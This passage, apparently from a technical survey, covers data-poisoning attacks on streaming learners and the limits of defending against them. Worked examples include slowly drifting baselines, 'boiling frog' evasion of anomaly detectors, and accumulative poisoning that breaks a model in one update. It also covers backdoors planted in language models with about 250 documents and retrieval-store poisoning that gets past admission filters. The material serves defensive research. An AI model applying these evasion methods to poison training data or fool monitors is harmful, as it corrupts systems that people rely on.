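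Suppose that the filtered mean has already fallen to *d* km/h below 50. The next round goes as follows:

1. The filter keeps H honest reports, about 907 with a cut-off of two standard deviations (*c* = 20) and about 649 with a cut-off of one (*c* = 10). These numbers hardly change while *d* is small.
2. Because the filter is now off-centre, it discards more fast phones than slow ones, so the mean of the honest reports it keeps also falls. For small *d* it falls by *rd*, where *r* = 2*k*φ(*k*)/*p*. Here *k* is the cut-off in standard deviations, φ(*k*) is the height of the standard bell curve at *k*, and *p* is the share of honest reports kept. This gives *r* = 0.226 for the wider cut-off and 0.709 for the narrower one.
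3. The 50 poisoned reports lie *d* + *c* below 50, and the filter keeps all of them.
4. The mean stops moving when the new value equals the old one, that is, when [H*rd* + 50(*d* + *c*)] / (H + 50) = *d*. Solving for *d* gives *d* = 50*c* / [H(1 − *r*)].

With the wider cut-off, *d* = 1,000 / (907 × 0.774), or about 1.4 km/h. With the narrower one, *d* = 500 / (649 × 0.291), or about 2.65 km/h. Solving the equations without the small-*d* approximation gives 1.4 and 2.7 km/h, respectively.

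The tighter filter therefore does almost twice as badly. It is even slightly worse than no filter, because without one the attacker can lower the mean by only 2.5 km/h. The table compares this filter with one centred on the true mean of the honest readings, which an operator could build only with clean data.

| Cut-off | Honest reports kept at the start | Error if the filter is centred on the true mean | Error if the filter is centred on its own last mean |
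|---|---|---|---|
| None | 950 | 2.5 km/h | 2.5 km/h |
| 30 km/h | 947 | 1.5 km/h | 1.6 km/h |
| 20 km/h | 907 | 1.0 km/h | 1.4 km/h |
| 10 km/h | 649 | 0.7 km/h | 2.7 km/h |
| 5 km/h | 364 | 0.6 km/h | 50 km/h |

If the filter's centre is trustworthy, a tighter cut-off is always better here, because it forces the attacker to report speeds closer to the truth. But a filter centred on its own last mean also relies on honest reports above that mean to pull it back up, and a tight cut-off removes them. With a cut-off of 5 km/h, too few remain to balance the attacker's pull at any point. The mean keeps falling until the filter rejects every honest report, and it reaches zero after roughly 60 rounds.

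Counting rejections would not reveal the smaller shifts. With the 10 km/h cut-off, the filter discards about 317 of 1,000 reports per round when all the phones are honest, and about 318 once the attack has settled. The count barely changes because the filter rejects a slightly larger share of a smaller number of honest reports, and never rejects the attacker's. Rejections rise noticeably only in the runaway case, from 617 to 950. The operator cannot fix the centre at 50, because rain and rush hour also change the honest mean.

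### Growing by 5% a week

Some detectors also learn how much variation is normal, and an attacker can shift that estimate as well. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) studies a detector that monitors the links of a large computer network. It uses a week of measurements to learn the four main patterns in which traffic on different links rises and falls together. The following week, it raises an alarm when traffic departs too far from these patterns. An attacker who plans to flood part of the network can first add irregular traffic there, so that the detector learns to treat large swings as normal. In the road example, the equivalent attack has half the fifty phones report 0 and half report 100.

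On measurements from Abilene, an American research network, the unpoisoned detector missed 4% of floods. When the attacker spent a week adding an average of 10% to the traffic on the affected links, the detector missed 24%. When the attacker worked more slowly, adding enough traffic to raise the volume by 5% from one week to the next over three weeks, it missed half. Rubinstein and colleagues call this strategy the "boiling frog", after the story of a frog that fails to notice slowly heated water. Each week's data differ only slightly from those the detector learned the week before, and ordinary growth could explain the difference.

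In *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009), the same group attribute the weakness to learning what is normal from recent traffic, which invites attackers to manipulate that traffic. They also found that poisoning upsets the balance between false alarms and missed attacks, making the detector worse in both respects. *The Frog-Boiling Attack* (Chan-Tin, Feldman and colleagues, 2012) applies the same idea to network coordinate systems, which computers use to estimate the delays between one another.

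### Damage stored up for one ordinary batch

A slow attack on a baseline changes it gradually, so an operator could find the change by comparing this month's baseline with last year's. By contrast, the attack in *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) leaves a model's accuracy almost intact until a single update ruins it.

The attack relies on how neural networks learn. Training on a batch of examples moves the model a small step, of size β, in the direction that reduces its error on that batch. The resulting change in its error on other examples is approximately

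−β (g · h),

where g and h are the gradients for the batch and for the other examples, meaning the directions in which each error rises fastest. In a healthy model the two point roughly the same way, so g · h is positive and learning from one batch also helps with the rest. The attacker alters a long series of updates to serve two aims. Each update still resembles an honest one closely enough to maintain accuracy, but it also makes g · h a little smaller for one particular future batch. Once g · h is strongly negative, learning from that batch makes the model worse at everything else, even if nobody has tampered with the batch itself.

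Pang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 in a simulation of federated learning, in which many devices compute updates to a shared model and send those instead of their data. The model was 83.38% accurate after 20,000 honest updates and still 82.09% accurate after 1,000 altered ones. One update on an ordinary, clean batch then reduced its accuracy to 27.66%. In a related test, the clean batch did no harm after 50 altered updates but reduced accuracy to about 42% after 500.

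An operator who checked accuracy after every update would have seen it fall by 1.3 percentage points over 1,000 updates, then collapse in a single update, so the alarm would go off only after the model was damaged. Restoring the version from just before the collapse wouldn't fully solve the problem, because that version is already primed and the same batch would break it again. The operator would need a copy from before the altered updates began. Testing each new version before release, as the Cursor engineers do, would at least keep the broken model from reaching users.

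The main defence in the test was gradient clipping, which caps the size of each update. The attack reduced accuracy to 27.66% even with a loose cap. Under the same cap, a single poisoned update with no preparation reduced accuracy only to 72.07%, so preparation made the attack much more damaging. Without any cap, one crude poisoned update with no preparation could reduce accuracy to about 10%, the level of random guessing among ten classes. Making the loose cap ten times tighter kept accuracy at 69.54% after the attack, and making it a hundred times tighter kept it at 80.98%. However, tight caps also slow learning from clean data. They protected less well on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, where accuracy fell to about 51% even under the tightest cap tested.

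Pang and colleagues also ran four anomaly detectors on altered images. The detectors rated images from the preparation phase as less unusual than those from a conventional poisoning attack. The comparison covers only the detectors' scores, so it doesn't show what share of the images a filter would have caught.

The main result doesn't carry over to attackers who can only supply data. In federated learning, a corrupt device sends numbers that directly change the model. When the attacker could only alter images slightly, the final update reduced accuracy by about 3 to 12 percentage points, even though the attacker had altered every image during the preparation. In a test where the attacker altered a tenth of each batch, accuracy fell by at most about 6 points. The attacker also has to know in advance, or supply, the batch that will eventually do the damage, because each alteration is calculated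 from it. Someone who controls fifty phones on a road or a tenth of a chatbot's ratings is in a much weaker position.

### Early poison and late poison

In Kloft and Laskov's analysis, a long memory protected the centre because the items that counted most were clean. Wang and Chaudhuri studied an attacker who is present from the first item and may change at most K examples in a stream of length T. The targets are simple classifiers that learn from one example at a time. The semi-online attacker maximises the error rate of the finished classifier, f(w_T), where f(w) is the error rate of a classifier with weights w. The fully-online attacker maximises the sum of the error rates of all versions, f(w₁) + f(w₂) + … + f(w_T).

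They compared three schedules for the learner's step size, which determines how much each example changes the model. The step can stay constant, shrink slowly (in proportion to 1/√t after t examples) or shrink fast (in proportion to 1/t). By the hundredth example, the slow schedule has reduced the step to a tenth of its first value and the fast one to a hundredth.

The attacker's best timing depended on the learner's step size and on whether the target was the final classifier (the semi-online setting) or every version of it (the fully-online setting). With a constant or slowly shrinking step, attacks on the final classifier concentrated on the end of the stream, where few honest examples follow to undo the harm. Attacks aimed at every version began early, and on some datasets spread over the whole stream, because an early change damages all the later versions. With a fast-shrinking step,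 attacks concentrated on the beginning in both settings. Learners with a fast-shrinking step were also the most vulnerable overall, and the semi-online setting seemed easier to attack than the fully-online one.

The experiments used streams of 400 items, including spam emails and pictures of boots and sandals. Attacks that took order into account generally did more damage than reversing labels or using an attack designed for batch learning, which put its poison at random positions. The exception was a simple two-dimensional artificial dataset.

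Wang and Chaudhuri suspect that a classifier is easy to attack when it depends heavily on a few examples, whether the first ones or the last. They suggest averaging the classifiers from the second half of the stream so far, but they did not test this. Averaging would presumably make the system slower to follow real changes, as a long memory does in Kloft and Laskov's detector.

### Planning several items ahead

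Wang and Chaudhuri's attacker knows the whole stream in advance, which no real attacker does. Zhang and colleagues removed this assumption a year later by treating poisoning as a control problem, like steering a vehicle in gusty wind. The state of the system is the current model together with the item that has just arrived. The attacker's control is the altered item passed on to the learner. Each step has a cost,

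λ × (distance of the model from the attacker's goal) + (size of the alteration),

where λ expresses how much the attacker cares about the goal compared with staying inconspicuous. The attacker tries to minimise the total over time, with later steps counting slightly less, and replans after every item.

In one experiment, a learner received 500 numbers from two overlapping groups and tried to locate the centre of each, while an attacker tried to push the centres apart. The attacker's success was measured by a total loss, which it wanted to keep low. The loss was 3,643 with no attack and 3,372 with a greedy attacker, who minimises the loss at each step without looking ahead. The planner reduced it to 1,265, close to the 1,256 achieved by an attacker who knew all 500 numbers in advance. In seven of ten tests on real data, the planner also matched the attacker with advance knowledge. In the other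 three, it planned less far ahead to save computing time and did less well. The greedy attacker achieved little in any of the tests. An attacker's ignorance of future data therefore gives the learner little protection, at least when the honest data keep the same distribution, as they did in all these tests.

This seems to conflict with Kloft and Laskov, who proved that the greedy attack on their detector is the best possible when the attacker controls all the incoming data and each item has a fixed weight. But the two results assume different penalties for the attacker. Kloft and Laskov's attacker incurs no penalty for an item at the edge of the accepted region, and every such item moves the centre by the same amount, so planning doesn't help. Zhang and colleagues' attacker incurs a penalty for each alteration, and the total is lower if it makes large changes early to move the model quickly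 to the goal, then holds it there with small ones. In several of the tests, the planner's penalties rose steeply over the first 50 items, above those of the greedy attacker, before planning gave better results.

The most conspicuous poison may arrive in the first minutes of an attack, and the items needed to keep a model poisoned can look almost normal. A detector that starts up or resets its baseline after those first minutes would learn from already poisoned data.

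In later work, Zhang and colleagues let the attacker alter every item in the stream, while Bose and colleagues limited the attacker to a share ε of the items and were able to prove upper limits on the harm for some learners. Pang and colleagues extended the planned attack to neural networks, which Wang and Chaudhuri had left as an open problem, and showed that the harm need not appear gradually. All of these attacks were run in simulation, against learners whose workings the attacker knew or that the attacker could practise on beforehand.

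## What contaminated data can and cannot reveal on their own

When the average reported speed on a road falls from 50 km/h to 47.5 km/h, the cause may be rain or false readings from fifty phones. Clean readings from last month can confirm that the average has changed, but they can't show why, because they predate both possible causes. Fresh clean readings would show which is responsible, but the operator would need them every time conditions change. Without them, the operator has only the stream, and there are proven limits on what anyone can infer from it.

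### Real drift and adversarial drift

Many systems that learn from streams include a drift detector, a program that decides when the data have changed enough for the model to need retraining. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) reviews more than a dozen. DDM, one of the oldest, treats a rise in the classifier's error rate as a sign of drift. ADWIN splits a window of recent items into older and newer parts and reports drift when their averages differ by more than a threshold. Detectors typically have two alarm levels. At the warning level, the system starts storing recent items and training a new classifier on them in the background. At the drift level, the new classifier replaces the old one.

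These detectors measure how much the data have changed and ignore what the new items contain. An attacker can therefore fake a change while the honest data are stable, and the resulting alarm will make the system switch to a classifier trained on poisoned data. An attacker can also keep sending data that resemble the old data during a real change, so that the system adapts late or never.

Korycki and Krawczyk call such manipulation adversarial concept drift and divide it into two types. In instance-based attacks, the poisoned items are unrelated to one another, such as single items with false labels. These attacks rarely trigger a false alarm, but they slow or distort adaptation to real changes. In concept-based attacks, the poisoned items form a consistent pattern, as a real new kind of data would. These attacks are more dangerous because methods that look for isolated anomalies miss them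 and the classifier may learn the false pattern in full.

Their own detector is a small neural network, a restricted Boltzmann machine, that learns to compress and reconstruct recent items. It works on small batches:

1. Reconstruct each new item and measure the error, which is large if the item is unlike the data the network has learned from.
2. Average the errors over the batch and compute their trend over recent batches.
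3. Signal drift if the earlier trend no longer helps to predict the later one.
4. Update the network, limiting the influence of extreme items and switching off inputs that look corrupted.

Korycki and Krawczyk compared the new detector with five established ones on twelve streams, using the same type of classifier with each. They gave 5% to 25% of items random false labels, or inserted 10 to 100 false concepts of 250 items each. They scored each detector by comparing its classifier's performance on poisoned and clean streams. Their formula gives the share of performance lost, but they treat higher scores as better, so the scores presumably show the share kept. Averaged over the twelve streams, the new detector scored 0.82 against false labels and 0.75 against false concepts, while the best of the others scored 0.66 and 0.46. When only 5% to 30% of items had labels, the scores against false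 concepts fell to 0.66 for the new detector and 0.34 for the best of the others.

The new detector is clearly more robust to these attacks, but none of them was designed to defeat it. It also depends on Korycki and Krawczyk's assumption that a real change will appear more and more as the stream continues, while an attack will come in bursts that make up a small part of the data. An attacker who keeps sending a consistent false pattern doesn't fit that assumption.

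Ordinary drift alarms are also poor evidence of poisoning. *Online AutoML* (2026) checked whether alarms from EDDM, a common drift detector, coincided with poisoned items in data from networks of connected devices. None did when the poisoning consisted of false labels, and few did when it consisted of added noise, including only 1 of 24 alarms in one test.

Different monitors can fail in different ways, which is a reason to combine them. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, found that attacks designed for malware classifiers work differently against the accompanying drift detectors. Begoli (2023), in *Poster*, a short conference paper, outlines StreamToxWatch, an early-stage design that combines monitors of incoming data, adversarial drift and model performance. Begoli combines them because the statistical baselines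 in distributed streams keep changing. But more monitors add little if they all depend on corrupted evidence. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes this problem in fraud detection with delayed labels, where the poisoned labels are part of the record the operator would use to check the model. The paper concludes that monitoring alone can't solve it.

### How much an attacker can hide

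A calculation shows how much ambiguity remains even with unlimited data. Suppose the honest speeds follow either distribution P or distribution P′, and the attacker controls a share ε of the reports. The attacker wants the operator to see the same mixture in both cases.

The total variation distance between P and P′, written TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. The attacker can proceed as follows:

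1. Draw the curves of P and P′, both scaled down by 1 − ε to leave room for the attacker's reports.
2. At every speed, take the higher of the two curves. The area under this upper outline is (1 − ε)(1 + TV).
3. If the honest data follow P, send reports at the speeds where P′ is higher, just enough to fill the gap up to the outline. If they follow P′, fill the gap on the other side. Either way, this takes a share (1 − ε)TV of all reports.
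4. Spend any remaining reports identically in both cases.

The plan works if the attacker has enough reports for step 3, that is, if (1 − ε)TV ≤ ε, or

TV ≤ ε/(1 − ε).

The operator then sees the same distribution in both cases, so no statistical method can tell them apart. *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (2015) uses this argument to prove that estimates of the covariance of normally distributed data have an error proportional to ε that more data cannot remove.

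In the road example, ε is 5%, so the limit is 0.05/0.95, or 0.0526. For two bell curves with the same standard deviation σ and means δ apart, the distance is 2Φ(δ/2σ) − 1, where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. With σ = 10 km/h, the distance reaches 0.0526 when δ is 1.32 km/h.

For example, the honest mean might be 50.66 km/h while the attacker's fifty phones report slow speeds, or 49.34 km/h while they report fast ones. In both cases, all 1,000 reports together average 50 km/h. In the first case, the attacker's phones would report about 37.5 km/h on average, and usually at most one would report less than 20, so their reports don't look odd. An operator who estimates the honest mean as 50 is off by 0.66 km/h in either case, and any other estimate is further off in one of them.

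The median achieves this minimum. An attacker shifts it most by putting all the false reports on one side, which moves the median of the mixture to the point where 0.95 × Φ(z) = 0.5, so z = 0.066, or 0.66 km/h. The fifty phones that report 0 lower the mean by 2.5 km/h but the median by only 0.66 km/h, apart from the random variation in any sample of 1,000. The same calculation gives the limits for other values of ε.

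| Attacker's share (ε) | Largest difference in honest means that can stay hidden | Unavoidable error, achieved by the median |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.25 km/h | 0.13 km/h |
| 5% | 1.32 km/h | 0.66 km/h |
| 10% | 2.8 km/h | 1.4 km/h |
| 20% | 6.4 km/h | 3.2 km/h |
| 40% | 19 km/h | 9.7 km/h |
| 49% | 41 km/h | 21 km/h |

These figures assume that the operator knows the honest speeds follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. An operator who doesn't know the shape of the distribution can't rule out that fifty reports of 0 come from honest drivers queuing to turn off, in which case the true mean is 47.5.

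The argument also holds only if the operator sees nothing but the speeds. The operator could overcome the limit with a record of which phone sent each report, if the same fifty phones lied in every round. Clean readings from the operator's own cars would also work, but it would take several hundred of them to distinguish 50.66 from 49.34 at two standard errors.

### The same limit over time

An attacker can use the same trick to hide a change. Suppose the fifty phones report slow speeds while the honest mean is 50.66, then switch to fast speeds when rain lowers that mean to 49.34. The mixture stays exactly the same, so no drift detector can detect the rain's effect. *Adversarially robust change point detection* (2021) notes that attackers may be able to cancel real changes this way or create spurious ones.

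Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Online change point detection under heavy-tailedness and contamination*, worked out what this means for an operator who must decide as data arrive. In their model, the honest mean shifts once, by an amount κ measured in units of the normal spread, after Δ items. The attacker's share never exceeds ε, which is below one half. For honest data with tails like a bell curve's, no method can detect the shift reliably if κ is below the larger of

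ε√log(1/ε) and 1/√Δ,

up to constant factors. With ε = 5%, the first term is about 0.09, or 0.9 km/h on the road, the same order of magnitude as the 1.32 km/h above. The second term reflects how well the operator knew the old mean before it changed. If the honest data have heavier tails, with extreme values more common, the threshold is higher. When the operator can assume only that the variance is limited, it rises to about √ε, or 2.2 km/h.

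Above the threshold, detection is possible but takes time. For moderate shifts, the delay is proportional to 1/κ², so a shift half as large takes four times as long to detect. A single item can't confirm even a very large shift, because that item may be poisoned. With ε = 5%, the chance that a given run of items is entirely poisoned is 1 in 20 for one item, 1 in 400 for two and 1 in 8,000 for three. Tang and colleagues find that for very large shifts the delay is proportional to 1/log(1/ε), which fits this reasoning.

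All these thresholds depend on ε, which operators rarely know. They can compute the median without it, but not the margin of error. A median of 50 km/h could be off by 0.66 km/h if ε is 5% and by 3.2 km/h if it is 20%. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals* (2024) proves that, for bell-curve data, a range that reliably contains the true mean must be exponentially wider when ε is unknown than when it is known. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* (2026), a follow-up for data with many dimensions, explains that the range must allow for contamination even when the data contain no poison. Operators with clean data therefore get a wider range than they would if they knew the data were clean.

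### When honest data are the minority

In the table, the unavoidable error rises steeply as ε approaches one half. At one half it is unbounded, because the attacker can copy the honest data exactly, shifted to any other speed, and nothing in the data shows which half is genuine. Any method that returns a single answer from contaminated data alone must therefore assume that most of the data are honest, or make some other assumption that distinguishes the honest data from the attacker's.

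*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) shows that even without an honest majority, it is possible to produce a short list of candidate answers, at least one of which is close to the truth. This is called list-decodable learning. Suppose that 1,000 phones report traffic speeds, but only 300 report their true speeds, which are around 50 km/h. An attacker controls the rest and has 350 report around 20 to imitate a jam and 350 report around 80 to imitate a clear road. The operator can't tell which group is honest but can narrow the answer down to three speeds. The list stays short because a false group must be about as large as the honest one to be credible, and the data can contain only a few groups of that size. Poisoned data that are too similar to the honest data to form a separate group can't shift the answer far.

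A few trusted readings can then identify the right candidate. Charikar and colleagues call this semi-verified learning and estimate that the number of verified items needed to choose among m candidates is proportional to log m. In the example, if the true mean is 50, a single reading from the operator's own car would be closer to a wrong candidate about 13% of the time, and the average of three readings would be about 1% of the time. Collecting three new readings each hour is far easier than collecting the 100 to 10,000 clean examples that most of the batch defences use.

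These guarantees require the honest items to be independent draws from one distribution with limited variance. The verified items must come from the same distribution, so readings from before the rain can't be used. The proofs cover averages and other convex problems, which have no misleading local optima, but they don't cover neural networks. The candidates can also be imprecise. If a share α of the data is honest, the error is proportional to σ/√α, apart from logarithmic factors. That is about 18 km/h when σ is 10 km/h and α is 30%, leaving out a constant factor. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) notes that the low accuracy of earlier lists also limited the final answer, since trusted data can only be used to choose among the listed candidates.

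### A minority over the year can be a majority for an hour

Honest data can be the majority in a stream overall but a minority at a particular time or place. At three in the morning, there may be twenty honest phones on the road and fifty of the attacker's. The attacker's share over the whole day is small, but at that hour it is 71%, so the attacker's data determine the median.

Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025) tested an extreme case of this in *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*. In continual learning, a model learns a series of tasks, and in the version they studied, it keeps no examples from earlier ones. They split CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes, into a first task with 50 classes and five more with ten each. The attacker supplied the data for one of the later tasks, knew nothing about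 the other tasks and had no access to the model. The attack distorted the pictures, for example by blurring them, and left their labels correct.

With LwF, a common training method, distorting every picture in the task reduced the model's final accuracy over all classes from 48.8% to 39.1%. Distorting only half of the classes, or 5% of all the training data, reduced it to 39.9% and did more damage to later tasks than distorting all of them. The model apparently learned to recognise the distortion instead of the objects. When the researchers trained a model on all the data at once, the same distortions harmed almost only the classes in the poisoned task, because clean pictures from other classes protected the rest of the model. The continual learner had no such pictures to learn from while it learned the poisoned task.

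The damage varied a lot with the training method. The same two attacks reduced final accuracy by only 1 to 2 percentage points with another method, EWC, which was much less accurate to begin with. The attack also became much weaker when the attacker distorted 80% of the pictures in the chosen classes rather than all of them, so a modest number of clean examples in those classes may be enough to weaken it.

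The operator would have trouble noticing the poisoning. The usual check is to hold back some of the new data and measure the model's accuracy on them, but those data are poisoned too. In the tests, accuracy on the held-back data looked reasonable, while accuracy on clean pictures was much worse.

Pawlak and colleagues therefore propose to save the model before each task, measure how much its internal responses change during training, and restore the saved version if the change is too large. The threshold comes from an early task that the operator assumes is clean, so the method still needs a small clean reference set. The detector caught 80% of the attacks on whole tasks and 60% of those on half the classes, with overall accuracy of 92.3% and 86.2%, respectively. But 92% of the test tasks were clean, so a detector that never raised an alarm would have been 92% accurate. By these figures,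 about half of the alarms were false in the whole-task test and about two thirds in the half-class test.

Keeping some earlier examples would avoid this limit if they were unpoisoned. Mixing data from several suppliers in every task should also help, because no single supplier could supply all of a task's data.

### Two hundred and fifty documents

An attacker can also do harm with so little poison that ε is almost zero. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in their training data. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and the larger ones learned from more text. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The attack succeeded if a model wrote normally without the trigger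 but produced gibberish after it.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training data. If the ordinary documents were as long as the poisoned ones, there would be about 155 million of them, and someone who read 10,000 documents at random would have a 1.6% chance of seeing a poisoned one.

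Gibberish would be fairly easy to filter out, but Souly and colleagues chose it because they could measure the poison's effect during training. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share in two other experiments. In one, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and in the other, it made a model comply with harmful requests. Further training on clean text weakened the language-switching backdoor slowly, and the rate depended on how the poison had been mixed in.

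A defence based on proportions is of little use here. If an attacker controlled 0.00016% of the phones on the road, the unavoidable error in the average speed would be about 0.00002 km/h, which any operator could ignore. Discarding the most unusual 1% of documents would remove thousands of times more text than the attacker contributed and might still miss the poison. Much as with the ratings about the invented "wag", the attacker supplies all the relevant data, since no honest document contains the trigger. The total variation argument remains true, but its limit on harm applies to quantities that depend on all the data, and a backdoor depends on a tiny part of them.

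Other kinds of damage depend on the share of data that is poisoned. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026), corrupting a share ε of a model's training text increases its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, on clean text by approximately Cεᵃ, where C and *a* depend on the model's size and how long it has trained.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tests a case between these two, in which the attacker posts in public discussions to make a model favour one of two named alternatives. The attack has no trigger, but its target is narrow. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, preferred the attacker's choice 55.3% of the time without poison, 58.3% with 0.001% of the text poisoned and 73.9% with 0.1% poisoned. Later training to follow instructions removed much of the effect, especially in larger models, which kept less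 than 15% of it.

To find rare poison, an operator needs to group the data by what the attacker is targeting, so that the few poisoned items make up a large share of some group. This would be easy if the operator knew the trigger, but without it the number of possible groups is enormous.

### Backdoors that look like natural features

An operator who found the poisoned examples might not recognise them as poison. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that without assumptions about the data or the attack, a backdoor can't be distinguished from an ordinary feature of the data. They pasted realistic hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large image collection, and left the labels correct. A model trained on the altered collection tended to classify pictures of other things as cats when they contained a hat. But a collection in which many cats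 wear hats could also arise without an attacker.

Some backdoors arise without an attacker. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make a model trained on the unaltered ImageNet classify the whole picture as "tennis ball". Other researchers found that antlers have a similar effect for deer in CIFAR-10. A detector that looks for small patterns with a strong influence on the model would have to flag these natural features too.

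According to Khaddaj and colleagues, every defence against backdoors therefore relies on some assumption, whether or not its designers state it, and an attacker who violates the assumption can get past the defence. They identify four kinds:

- Poisoned and clean examples form separate groups inside the neural network. Attackers can design poison that blends in.
- The trigger is small or has a particular shape. A hat isn't small.
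- Poisoned examples don't help the model to classify clean ones. Some clean-label attacks do help it.
- The features that matter appear in more examples than the attacker can alter. Many useful features are rare.

Their own assumption is that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data. Let g(k) be a model's average performance on pictures that have a certain feature, after training on exactly k pictures that have it. The strength of the feature is then

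s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k),

the improvement from one more example. An effective backdoor must be strong for some k, because the model doesn't respond to the trigger without poison and responds reliably with it. If some natural feature is even stronger, the attacker could have used that one without poisoning anything.

Khaddaj and colleagues prove that their method finds exactly the poisoned pictures if the backdoor is sufficiently stronger than every other feature that appears in the same number of pictures. The proof also requires that adding up the influence of each training picture accurately predicts the model's behaviour. The practical version searches for groups of pictures that strongly support one another and removes the highest-scoring 10% or 20% of the data.

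In eight tests on CIFAR-10, models trained on the remaining pictures classified at least 83% of pictures with a trigger correctly. In the first test, the figure rose from 19.9% to 85.1%, while accuracy on clean pictures fell by 1.6 percentage points. One rival defence, which relied on the third assumption in the list, did about as well in most of the tests.

The strength assumption failed in one test, where 5% of the pictures were poisoned. The researchers estimated strength by training models on random halves of the data, and each half contained so much poison that one more poisoned picture made no difference. Training on random samples of 30% of the data solved the problem, but an operator wouldn't know in advance which sample size to use. The method also required training 100,000 models for each experiment, which rules it out for a stream that updates every few hours.

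Their general claim rests on examples like the cats with hats rather than a formal impossibility proof. It is persuasive mainly because whether a hat should count as evidence of a cat depends on what the model is for, and the training data don't settle that. Someone who knows the purpose can decide that hats are irrelevant, then reveal the fault by testing the model on new combinations of cats and hats. A record showing that all the cats with hats came from one supplier could also reveal it.

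### A new topic or a coordinated attack

The same ambiguity arises in searchable document stores when many similar documents arrive together. They might be a company's manuals for a new product or an attacker's false documents about one question. Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *Coverage Is Not Containment*, studied whether a filter can tell the two apart as they arrive.

One filter represents each document and a set of test questions as points in a space where related texts lie close together. It rejects any document that lies close to unusually many of the questions, since such a document could influence many answers. An attacker can evade this filter by writing ten documents that all lie close to one question and far from most others. Each passes the filter, and together they take all ten places in the search results for that question. In a test of a complete system with 100,000 documents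 and a language model, the model repeated the planted claim for 88% of the targeted questions, compared with none without the attack.

Filters that examine a whole batch did better. Ten nearly identical documents are easy to spot, so the attacker made them less alike. The best combination of batch checks still let through enough documents to take 4.5 of the ten places on average. Tightening the thresholds until 10% of ordinary uploads were wrongly flagged made no difference.

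Pathak and Sharma then prove a limit for every filter that sees only the positions of the documents and the test questions. If A is the distribution of attack batches and B that of legitimate ones,

detection rate − false positive rate ≤ TV(A, B).

The theorem follows from the definition of total variation distance, because "the filter flags this batch" is an event, and the probabilities of any event under A and B differ by at most TV(A, B). It assumes that the batches are the same size and that the filter uses only the positions. The theorem alone doesn't show that detection is hard, because A and B might be far apart.

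A classifier trained on thousands of batches separated attacks perfectly from ordinary uploads, including uploads on obscure topics. But it did no better than guessing at telling attacks from legitimate uploads placed in the same thinly covered regions that the attacker has to use. On a mixture that included such uploads, with the threshold set for a 1% false positive rate, it caught 4.2% of attacks and flagged 3.8% of the legitimate uploads placed in those regions.

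The evidence does not fully support the paper's claim that no filter at admission can stop the attack. One classifier's failure to find a difference can't prove that the total variation distance is close to zero, because another classifier might find one. The hardest legitimate uploads were also constructed by moving the positions of real batches to suitable places. If real uploads seldom land there, an operator could reject everything that does and lose few legitimate uploads. The theorem also covers only positions, so a filter that examines the text might still detect ten documents making the same unsupported claim. A check for unnatural language did not help, since the attack worked with fluent text.

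The improvement from extra information is more convincing. After documents enter the store, the operator can see which questions retrieve them. Many different questions retrieve genuine new material, while only the targeted question retrieves the attacker's documents. A detector that looked for recent documents retrieved by very few distinct questions caught all 300 attacks in a test that also included 300 legitimate uploads, at the same 1% false positive rate. The theorem would also not apply if the operator knew who uploaded the documents and had reason to trust some sources more than others.

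False documents can already affect answers while the detector is still collecting evidence from searches. Pathak and Sharma also note that an attacker could evade their detector by targeting popular questions, adding the documents slowly enough that they no longer count as recent, or poisoning the search record with fake searches that make the documents seem in demand.

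## Filters that build their baseline from the stream

An operator without clean data can still filter a stream if something else defines what normal data look like. That could be the stream's own past, a known limit on how much honest data vary, the current model, or knowledge from outside the stream. In each case, the filter relies on an assumption instead of a clean reference set.

### Many small models, one for each slice of time

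Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues (2008), in *Casting out Demons*, wanted to train detectors of network attacks on traffic that already contained some attacks. Their method works as follows:

1. Divide the traffic into slices of time, such as a few hours each.
2. Train a small model of normal traffic on each slice.
3. Let every model judge each item as normal or abnormal.
4. Discard the item if the share of models that judge it abnormal exceeds a threshold V, and train the final detector on the rest.

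Suppose there are 100 slices and a particular attack appears in five of them. The five models trained on those slices may treat the attack as normal, but the other 95 were trained without it, so about 95% of the votes label it abnormal. This result doesn't depend on how many attack items the five slices contain. An attacker who outnumbers the honest phones at three in the morning would therefore corrupt only the models trained on data from that time of night.

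Instead of relying on clean data, the filter assumes that an attack appears in few slices, so an attacker can evade it by persisting. If V is 50%, the poison has to appear in at least half of the slices, though perhaps only as a few items in each. Fifty phones sending false data around the clock would influence every model. Lowering V to 20% raises the requirement to 80% of the slices, but it does so for honest items too. The filter would then discard legitimate requests that people make only on Fridays, along with almost anything new.

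Cretu and colleagues suggest that sites share their models. Models trained at other sites would still flag an attacker who has poisoned one site's traffic for months, unless the attacker poisoned those sites too.

The method suits streams in that the operator can keep the small models and delete the traffic. But a new kind of legitimate item and a new kind of poison look the same when they first appear, since neither resembles the data the older models were trained on. Waiting for more slices exposes a brief attack but not a persistent one, which looks like concept drift.

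### Poison that moves the mean also raises the variance

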